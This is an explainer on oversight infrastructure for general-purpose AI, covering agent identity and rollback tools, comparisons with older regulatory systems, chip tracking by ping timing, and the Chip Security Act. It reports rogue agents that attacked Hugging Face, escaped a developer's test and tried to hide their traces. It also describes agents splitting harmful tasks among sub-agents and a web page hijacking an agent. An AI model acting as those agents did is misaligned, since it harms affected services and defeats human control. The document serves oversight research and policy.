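# Infrastructure for monitoring and controlling general-purpose AI

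## What existing oversight assumes and how general-purpose AI differs

Infrastructure for monitoring and controlling general-purpose AI consists of technical systems and institutions for tracking powerful AI and stopping it when it does harm. Some are in use, but many have only been proposed. They include registers of the chips that AI runs on, identity records for AI systems that act on someone's behalf, monitoring software, inspection of the companies that build AI, reporting duties, and laws on who pays for damage. Most of the proposals date from the 2020s, when AI systems moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

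Governments already oversee dangerous products, financial markets, nuclear material and computer networks, and much of the argument about AI is over how well those older systems can be applied to it. They developed on the assumption that products have a known use, people can be identified, inspectors can weigh materials, and events happen slowly enough for someone to intervene. General-purpose AI weakens all of these assumptions, though not equally, and some critics think existing institutions can handle it if they make fairly modest changes.

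### Basic terms

A general-purpose AI system can attempt a wide range of tasks, including ones nobody built it for. The same system may draft a contract, find a bug in a program and plan a trip. The European Union's 2024 AI Act similarly defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and competently performs many distinct tasks. The core of such a system is its model, in practice a very large file of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer, meaning a company or laboratory that trains AI models, sets those numbers by running enormous amounts of text and other data through the model.

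Many leading developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model has public weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, alter it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

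Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A high-end AI chip of 2023 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a single chip would take 10^10 seconds, or a little over 300 years, to reach that threshold. Ten thousand chips would take about 12 days at full speed, but more like a month in practice, because chips rarely all run at full speed during training.

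An agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as running code or making payments, with limited supervision. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from traditional software, which cannot adapt to a vague instruction. The principal is the person or organisation an agent acts for. An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own user, memory, tools and history. If a thousand customers open a travel company's booking agent, they are all using the same model and product, but there are a thousand instances, each with a different principal. If a malicious web page then tricks one instance into leaking card details, shutting them all down would be a crude response, because the other 999 have leaked nothing.

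### Drug and aircraft approval

In the United States, nobody may sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The manufacturer runs the trials, usually in three phases on growing numbers of people, and sends the results to the agency with a proposed label that names the disease and the patients the drug is for, known as the indication. FDA reviewers then decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks for that indication. After approval, a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must tell the agency within 15 days. The FDA can halt a trial, reject an application or withdraw an approval. The agency's drug centre approved only 50 novel drugs in 2024. Aircraft certification is similar. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies a design within stated operating limits, and it can ground every aircraft of that design, as it did with the Boeing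 737 MAX in March 2019.

Approval of this kind needs a fixed intended use so that reviewers know what to test. A general-purpose model has none. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, gives the example of phishing (sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords). An attacker may ask a model for a persuasive email, just as a marketing department would. The harm comes from how the attacker combines several innocent-looking steps, and the plan for combining them is in the attacker's own code, so testing the model before release cannot settle whether that email is safe.

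General-purpose AI also keeps changing after release. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, whereas an agent gains abilities whenever its user connects it to a new tool, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model. Drug law does allow some unapproved uses, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a condition that is not on its label. But a licensed professional makes that decision, and general-purpose agents mostly reach their users without a professional's involvement.

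Even a tool with a fixed use can be tested badly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal validation but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so the validation data already indicated which patients had it.

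Much of product approval still works when someone builds a general-purpose model into a particular product, because the product has an intended use. A diagnostic tool is a medical device whatever model runs inside it, and the FDA can test it against its stated purpose. Agents that belong to no sector lack this oversight. *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives early figures from the AI Agent Index, a public database of 67 deployed agents. Three quarters of them specialised in general computer use or software engineering, neither of which has an equivalent of the FDA. Fewer than 10 percent of developers reported an external safety evaluation, which a drug maker would need before it could sell a drug. These figures are nearly two years old.

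### Banks and stock markets

Financial oversight focuses on people more than products. A US bank must verify its customers' identities under "know your customer" rules, report cash transactions above $10,000, and send a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a Treasury bureau, when a payment looks like fraud or money laundering. Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. The bank can block a payment or close an account, and investigators use the reports to find the people behind suspicious payments.

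In the stock market, brokers and exchanges report every order, change, cancellation and trade to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database from which regulators can reconstruct a day's trading. The database receives hundreds of billions of records on a typical day. At most times of the trading day, a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index leads exchanges to halt US share trading for 15 minutes.

This kind of surveillance has to lead to someone the authorities can question, fine or prosecute, and an AI agent is not a legal person. Chan and colleagues point out that when an agent logs in to its user's bank account, its actions count by default as the user's, so the existing check still mostly works. The check is weaker on services that know their users only by a pseudonym, and there is nothing comparable when two agents deal directly with each other. An agent can also create sub-agents and split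 a harmful task among them. Fake identities that are easy to create add to the problem. For example, one person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and setting up multiple accounts to stream it. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face reported the break-in to the FBI without knowing who or what was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026).

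Financial markets offer an encouraging example of overseeing systems that act faster than people, though. Trading programs have outpaced human traders for decades. Regulators manage this partly because orders reach an exchange through a registered broker, who must run automatic risk checks before sending them and is accountable for what goes through. Circuit breakers also halt trading based on price alone, so nobody has to identify who caused the problem first. Regulators introduced new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, and Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as a case of institutions catching up with a new use of automation. AI agents on the open internet don't have to go through an intermediary like the broker, and several proposals for agents would in effect create one.

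### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in Vienna with 180 or so member states, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Plant operators measure and record what they hold, their government passes the accounts to the agency, and inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The yardstick is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which nobody can rule out a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium. For each accounting period the inspectors look at the material unaccounted for,

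MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

where PB is the stock at the beginning, X is what came in, Y is what went out and PE is the stock physically present at the end. A result well above measurement error calls for an explanation. The IAEA cannot seize anything itself. Its Board of Governors can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The formula does not detect the theft of a model's weights by copying. A thief who copies the file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing and MUF is zero. The thief can then make a thousand more copies at almost no cost. Accounting for stock works when the material is scarce and cannot be in two places at once, which is not true of weights.

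AI chips are physical, expensive and made in a handful of factories, and proposals for nuclear-style inspection of AI mostly concern them. But scarce chips give weaker assurance than scarce plutonium, because training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and running a finished one takes far fewer. If open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, controlling the largest training runs probably delays the spread of a capability by about that long, unless someone also restricts the release of weights.

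Sites where people use agents are harder to count than sites where developers train models, and no inspectorate could visit them all. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says every organisation that gives agents credentials, tools and network access is like one "standing up its own small chemical plant", whose accidents can affect suppliers and strangers.

### Cybersecurity monitoring

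Companies mostly watch their own computer networks, or pay a specialist firm to do so. Software on each machine records what programs do and flags anything odd, such as a login from an unfamiliar device. Analysts review the flagged events and can cut a machine off from the network or cancel a password. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, operators of important services must send the authorities an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The volume of data is vast; Microsoft said in 2025 that it processed more than 100 trillion security signals a day.

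Detection already runs at machine speed, because no person can read 100 trillion signals. The response is still limited by human speed, since people have to decide what an alert means, wake a colleague, write a patch and persuade everyone to install it. That pace suits an attacker who also has to read, type and sleep. Cyber Security News reports that Hugging Face's log of the July attack held more than 17,000 events from many short-lived computing environments. Hugging Face's staff used their own AI agents to work out what had happened. Casper and Mindermann write that new models have abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities discovered in some critical software by over 1,000 percent. This helps defenders only if someone can also repair the flaws faster.

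OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may help defenders more than attackers. OpenAI built the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it has an interest in that framing. But the document also lists long-standing problems, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance.

This is one reason cybersecurity carries over better than the other three systems. The principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires, applies to agents almost unchanged. Casper and Mindermann list it first among ten principles for managing agents, which also include auditability and interruptibility. They add that practice is much less mature where many agents interact. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, cites experts who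 think "well-worn" security and policy choices can largely control the risks from AI models.

Safety engineering also applies to general-purpose AI. *STAMP/STPA* is a method from industries where accidents kill people. Analysts map who or what gives instructions to each part of a system, including its staff and managers, and what feedback comes back. They then ask how each instruction could cause harm by being absent, wrong, late or in force too long, and look for the causes. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the method to loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human authority and people cannot readily stop them. The method does not require the machine to be narrow or slow, which is probably why it fits.

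### Agent infrastructure

The older systems have plenty of rules and sanctions, but they mostly lack a way to connect those rules to a particular agent. Chan and colleagues call the missing pieces agent infrastructure, which they define as "technical systems and shared protocols external to agents" that mediate how agents interact with and affect their environments. By contrast, most safety research works on the AI system itself, for instance by filtering its training data or by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples). Chan and colleagues call these system-level interventions and want infrastructure to complement them.

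Chan and colleagues draw an analogy to road traffic. Driver training changes the driver, as fine-tuning changes an agent, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras shape how everyone drives, well trained or not. Licence plates link a car to a person without making that person's name public, because only certain people can look it up in the registry. Chan and colleagues want the same option for agents.

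The analogy makes the idea look somewhat better than it is. Public authorities run most roads and can keep cars without plates off them, but nobody runs the internet that way. Stealing a car's plates also takes more effort per theft than stealing digital credentials.

Chan and colleagues sort the infrastructure into three functions. Attribution ties actions and other information to agents, users or other actors. Interaction shapes how agents interact with the world. Response detects and remedies harmful actions. The table lists the infrastructure under each function, with a familiar counterpart from the paper.

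| Function | Piece | What it does | Familiar counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links an agent or its actions to a person or company | Licence plates |
| Attribution | Certification | Lets someone make, check and revoke claims about an agent | Certificates that vouch for a website's domain |
| Attribution | Agent IDs | Mark one instance and link to facts about it | Aircraft tail numbers |
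| Interaction | Agent channels | Keep agent traffic apart from other traffic | Guest Wi-Fi networks |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Flag an action so that someone can reject or correct it | Credit-card fraud detection |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Gives agents shared rules and addresses for messages | Slack or Google Docs among human staff |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce promises between agents | Escrow payments |
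| Response | Incident reporting | Collects and filters reports of harm | Confidential reporting in aviation |
| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo an agent's actions | Banks voiding fraudulent transactions |

Adoption is the obvious difficulty. A firm that installs an oversight layer or a rollback tool benefits immediately, even if no other firm does the same, but an agent ID is useless until other parties recognise it, and a communication protocol needs other users. Chan and colleagues draw a comparison with HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Browsers flag sites that lack it, and a certification system could similarly warn people and other agents to avoid agents without certain safeguards. This would give some leverage even over agents whose developers refuse to cooperate, since an agent can do less damage if others will not deal with it.

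Infrastructure can also make things worse. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks, and a 2009 study that Chan and colleagues cite found sites with its seal significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Rollbacks cannot reverse a physical injury, and easy rollbacks may tempt users to supervise their agents less. The paper catalogues research directions and supports them with precedents from other fields rather than trials. It makes a decent case that these tools would be useful but leaves open how well most of them would work.

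### The objection that AI is a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI calls for drastic new controls. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term allows for large effects. They argue that AI's large effects will take decades to arrive because they depend on changes in products, habits, organisations and laws, each of which happens at its own pace. Electric power barely showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. Safety rules slow adoption further where errors are dangerous, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that this will continue.

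If this is right, regulators have time to adapt sector by sector, as they did with steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning a society's capacity to take a shock and keep functioning. They would put most defences downstream of the model, where attacks land, through measures such as email filters, software maintenance and the screening of orders for biological materials. They reject nonproliferation, their term for limits on who can obtain powerful AI, including export controls, licences and bans on open-weight models. They argue that malicious actors would ignore the licences, that surveillance of data centres would become less practical as training costs fell, and that if only a few suppliers were permitted, one flaw could affect everyone at once.

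This argument applies to only some oversight infrastructure. The same essay recommends early warning systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events, transparency rules for developers and whistleblower protection, on the ground that these help however AI develops.

The two have since refined their position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stressed that normal does not mean mundane or predictable. Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, and named recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, as the leading candidate. The bigger revision came after the Hugging Face attack. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid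 too little attention to dangers that arise while developers are still building and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas like cybersecurity. They still think their main claims held up, because the rogue agents were discovered while still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, as one would expect if danger grows gradually.

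The first of those concessions matters a lot for oversight. Slow adoption, on which the original argument relies, protects society from products that hospitals and banks have yet to install, but not from an agent that escapes from a developer's own test.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. These findings are hard to reconcile with the prediction that safety concerns would slow adoption for exactly these uses.

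Other replies dispute the premise. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. She warns that AI may be very different from "normal" technology and calls for urgent work on governance and on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend). An essay's popularity has no bearing on whether it is right, but the call for governance applies even if AI arrives slowly, because institutions would still have to decide how to use the extra time. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute reduces to whether AI can eventually match the full range of human ability. That may well be true of the dispute about jobs, theahura's main example, but oversight depends on it much less, because an agent that is worse than a person at most things can still act anonymously,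 run as a thousand copies and do considerable damage before anyone reads the first alert.

The incidents of 2026 are weak evidence that the old oversight methods have failed, because often nobody had applied them. Casper and Mindermann judge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and Kapoor and Narayanan say the same of the Hugging Face attack. Both pairs also think existing methods will not stay adequate without further work. Kapoor and Narayanan call the control of AI agents an unsolved problem that goes beyond applying 30-year-old security practice, and Casper and Mindermann want stronger incentives and accountability so that developers adopt the methods they already have.

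By November the camps had moved further towards each other. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe existing institutions as a source of stability that needs "serious reforms", and call resilience the most neglected defence. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes a similar case for resilience in national AI strategy, and Casper and Mindermann's report now treats it as a research area in its own right. None of this implies replacing the FDA, the bank examiners or the courts. AI Frontiers notes that existing law already applies to agents. The stronger argument for new infrastructure is that these bodies will need facts no existing system reliably provides, such as which agent acted, on whose behalf and with what permissions.

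### The jobs the infrastructure must do

Supplying those facts and acting on them involves six tasks. Locating means knowing where the chips and large data centres are, and nuclear accounting is the nearest model. Identifying means linking an agent instance to the person or organisation it acts for, as a bank links an account to a customer. Observing covers what developers do in their laboratories and what agents do once they are running. Restricting means setting limits in advance, through permissions, licences or a requirement to prove that an action is safe. Stopping includes halting an agent and, where possible, undoing what it did. Assigning responsibility means deciding who answers for the harm and who pays.

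The jobs depend on each other. Without identification, the travel company from the earlier example would have to stop all thousand instances to stop the one that was hijacked. A court also has little evidence for dividing blame if there are no records of what an agent did, and many parties may share that blame. Casper and Mindermann divide responsibility for agents among developers, the businesses that deploy them, cloud providers and open-source projects.

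Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do and favour more investment in ways to control agents, so observing AI systems, stopping them and assigning responsibility for them are largely common ground. The disagreement is over locating and restricting AI, at least when that means tracking data centres or licensing who may build powerful systems.

An open-weight model on a private machine is the hardest case for nearly all of the jobs. No provider logs its activity or can cut off its access, and its owner may have removed its original safeguards. Chan and colleagues suggest relying on reports from the people and agents that such a system deals with. These reports would reveal some of its actions after the fact, if those affected notice them.

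## Tracking the chips and data centres that AI runs on

Finding powerful AI mostly means finding the hardware it runs on. Training a model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and chips. Data and algorithms are as easy to copy as model weights, and people change employers, but making an advanced chip requires a factory that costs billions of dollars. A single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the specialised chips used for frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Few companies design these chips, either. Nvidia's chips provide over 60 percent of total AI computing capacity, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to estimates in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production*.

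Large data centres are also conspicuous. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The leading one in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware, and needed 300 megawatts of power, as much as 250,000 households. A grid operator has to know about a load of that size, and satellites can photograph the buildings.

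Outsiders can therefore already make rough counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database contains shipment estimates based on financial reports and company disclosures, and Epoch AI also uses customs data to estimate how many chips each country has. But these totals don't show which buyer received a particular chip, or whether that buyer still has it.

Most work on tracking chips aims to help enforce export controls, a narrower goal than overseeing AI. Since 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. To catch smugglers, it needs to know whether a chip has crossed a border. Someone overseeing AI would also need to know who is using the chip and for what, which its location doesn't show.

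### A chip register

A register would list each chip's identity number, its owner and the site where it runs. The entry would have to be updated after each sale or move. In June 2025 CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, proposed a similar system, in which BIS would use its existing powers to require notice whenever a company exports or re-exports a controlled chip or transfers its ownership.

Such a list is hard to keep accurate because chip designers often don't sell directly to the final user, and a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China, including through university purchases and shipment through Southeast Asia. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* recounts an allegation of earlier diversion,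 in which Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. A register that began at the point of export would have missed those chips, so the register would need to begin at the factory and record who really owns each buyer.

Even a complete register holds only what people declare, so if a buyer declares a site in Malaysia and then moves the servers elsewhere, the entry stays the same. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, more than twice the number in Colossus. Such estimates are very uncertain because they extrapolate from the schemes that investigators have found. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. But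 in December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smuggling was happening (Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

US authorities have tried hiding tracking devices in server shipments that they think smugglers are likely to divert, according to SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025). The devices can provide evidence for a criminal case, but following millions of chips this way for years would be laborious.

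### Timing a chip's reply

GPS is the obvious way to locate a chip, but satellite signals often can't get through data centre walls and an owner can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. The leading alternative is ping-based location verification, which measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. It relies on "landmark" servers at known places and a secret cryptographic key inside each chip. A check has four steps:

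1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can record a reply in advance. The bound on the distance d is

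d ≤ v × t / 2

where t is the round-trip time and v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10 ms round trip puts the chip within roughly 1,000 km. The true distance is usually well below that, since cables don't run straight and routers and the signing itself take time. A cautious regulator might use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 km per millisecond, because a radio link is faster than fibre. The same 10 ms then gives 1,500 km.

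Timing a chip's reply to a landmark server gives only a rough location, but this is often good enough. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. If a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a valid reply within 12 ms, the chip is not in China, even assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. The test is much less useful for a data centre in northern Vietnam, near the Chinese border.

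Delay can only make a chip look farther away, so a smuggler gains nothing by slowing the reply, but network congestion can make a chip that is where it should be fail the test. If the reply from a data centre in Malaysia takes 40 ms, the speed of light in fibre means the chip could be up to 4,000 km away. That range includes much of China, so the test can't rule out that the chip is there. Repeating the test helps because congestion varies, and the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on distance. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove smuggling.

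Relays don't defeat the bound either. A smuggler could leave a small computer at the approved site in Malaysia to forward each message to the real chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away. But the relay can't sign the reply, because the key is in the chip, so each message has to travel to Shenzhen and back, which adds at least 25 ms over fibre.

Stolen keys do defeat the method. If someone extracts the key from the chip and puts it in that small computer, the computer can answer at once and the landmark server will receive a valid signature from nearby. The method locates the key rather than the chip, so its reliability depends on how hard it is to separate the two. An attacker who had to open every chip with laboratory equipment might find this too expensive for a hundred thousand chips, but a software flaw that exposed keys across a whole product line would make extracting them cheap.

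An owner can also disconnect a chip from the internet, sometimes for good reasons, such as running a secure military or commercial site. Those sites need inspectors. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems keep checking that the others are still there. This doesn't show where the systems are, but a smuggler would have to move the whole group together.

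Developers have shown that the basic method works on existing hardware, Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool uses readings from servers and the delay in their communications to assess whether chips are at authorised sites.

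On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about half as many as Colossus had in March 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain what happens to companies that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports that work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100 or anything older.

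### What location checks cost and miss

The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It compares physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation by whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria.

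CSET researchers compared physical inspections with a ping system in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Inspectors have to travel to every site, while a server can test thousands more chips at almost no extra cost. CSET therefore recommends a central ping system, with inspectors following up on its leads.

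The report describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from a think tank that did much of the early work on the idea, was more optimistic. It estimated that a software scheme would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Servers are cheap, so much of the money would probably go to paying people to deal with alerts. If a million chips report every week and one in a thousand fails the check for an innocent reason, investigators face a thousand false alarms a week.

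CSET also advises BIS to let companies choose their own methods during a test period, after which it could mandate the best. One body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would be responsible for what is in effect a register of where each chip is meant to be, however often it changes hands. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, because a chip designer that ran them would be checking on its own customers.

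The paper argues that the system would help by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive, but that its advocates have paid too little attention to its shortcomings. It can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure quoted by Voltgrid News, so it can't reliably tell nearby data centres apart. Even that accuracy would require the server to time the reply to within about a third of a millisecond. Well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere it is not. Feldgoise describes the deterrent effect as unknowable. These limits support using the pings to tip off inspectors, but a passed test shouldn't be treated as proof that a chip is where it should be.

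### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. A House draft from July of that year, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the mechanisms that would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- periodic certification by a company with US headquarters that it still has secure control of the chips
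- ping-based verification through a trusted landmark server
- other methods that the Secretary of Commerce finds can verify location "with significant confidence"

Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed users or been tampered with. The Secretary could keep a record of each chip's location and user, but would not have to.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Rehman, a blogger who admits to having no legal background, objects that periodic audits give owners time to move incriminating items off-site before the auditors arrive, whereas nuclear inspectors also make unannounced visits. The deadline for the first mechanisms had moved from 180 days after enactment to a year. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, because the Secretary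 would have two years to assess them and two more to require them. These objections are fair, and the one about audits matters most because offline data centres would need audits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives never put anything in writing, but that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Newsroom America's report on the interview, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is not neutral, but Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking tool two weeks later makes "infeasible"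 hard to defend. "Untested" is still fair for a system that would cover most exported chips and face smugglers trying to evade it.

Nvidia also objects on security grounds, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Under the July 2025 draft of the bill, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, or any mechanism that hinders a chip's functions or weakens its cybersecurity, but the draft doesn't ban them either. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, therefore overstates the protection when it says in reply to Nvidia that the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms. Ping-based verification doesn't need a kill switch, since the server only reads a reply. The most likely harm from a hacked landmark server is a false alarm or a missed smuggler.

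The bill was close to becoming law in December 2026. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. It includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). On 9 December the text was due before the House Rules Committee, and both chambers had yet to vote on it. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026).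 A one-year deadline would then make the first mechanisms compulsory around December 2027.

### Cloud customers and large training runs

A company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of smuggling one in. The chip then passes every location check because it is where it is supposed to be. The remedy is to make cloud providers check their customers as banks do, by verifying each customer's identity and real owners, monitoring how much compute the customer rents and reporting anything suspicious.

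A rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would have required US cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would instead let providers report suspected misuse to the department voluntarily, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Providers lose revenue when they report a customer, so a voluntary scheme probably depends on their fear of bad publicity or of stricter rules later.

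BIS has since moved faster than Congress. Its new controls cover chip shipments and remote access to computing in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil (Bureaucracy Times, *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain*, 2026). Nvidia plans to apply the remote-access rules worldwide, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026).

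Identity checks work best on big customers. The earlier example of a training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP needed ten thousand chips for about a month, or roughly 7 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $14 million, and a provider would surely notice an order of that size. A customer who wanted to avoid attention could split the work among front companies and providers. Splitting slows training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. It hinders running many copies of a finished model much less, because each copy can work alone on a small account.

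Governments can also ask developers to report large training runs themselves. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on runs above 10^26 operations and on computing clusters above a certain size, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model meets the compute threshold. The duties that come with such thresholds belong to the regulation of developers, but a chip register would make the reports easier to check, because a count of chips limits how much training is possible:

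C ≤ N × F × T

Here C is the total compute, N the number of chips, F each chip's maximum speed and T the time. Ten thousand chips running at 10^15 operations a second need at least 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform 10^26 operations. If a developer with only that many registered chips announced a model trained with 10^26 operations after two months, it must have used other chips too. The formula can't be used to detect a developer that has enough chips but lies about how it used them. Chips that serve customers and chips that train the next model look much the same from outside the building, apart from some differences in power use and network traffic.

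### Chips that need a licence to run

The methods described so far produce information that someone still has to act on. A licensed chip would automatically stop working or slow down unless it regularly received a new signed permission.

In a typical design, the chip stores the licensing authority's public key and counts the time or operations it has used. When its allowance is nearly gone, the chip produces a random number. The authority signs a licence containing this number and a new allowance, and the chip checks the signature and resets its counter. An old licence won't work because it contains the wrong number. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip doesn't need a constant connection, since someone can carry the licence in on a memory stick. In 2024 James Petrie described a version that a firmware update could add to existing chips with certain common security features.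 Petrie warned that physical attacks on the hardware could defeat it.

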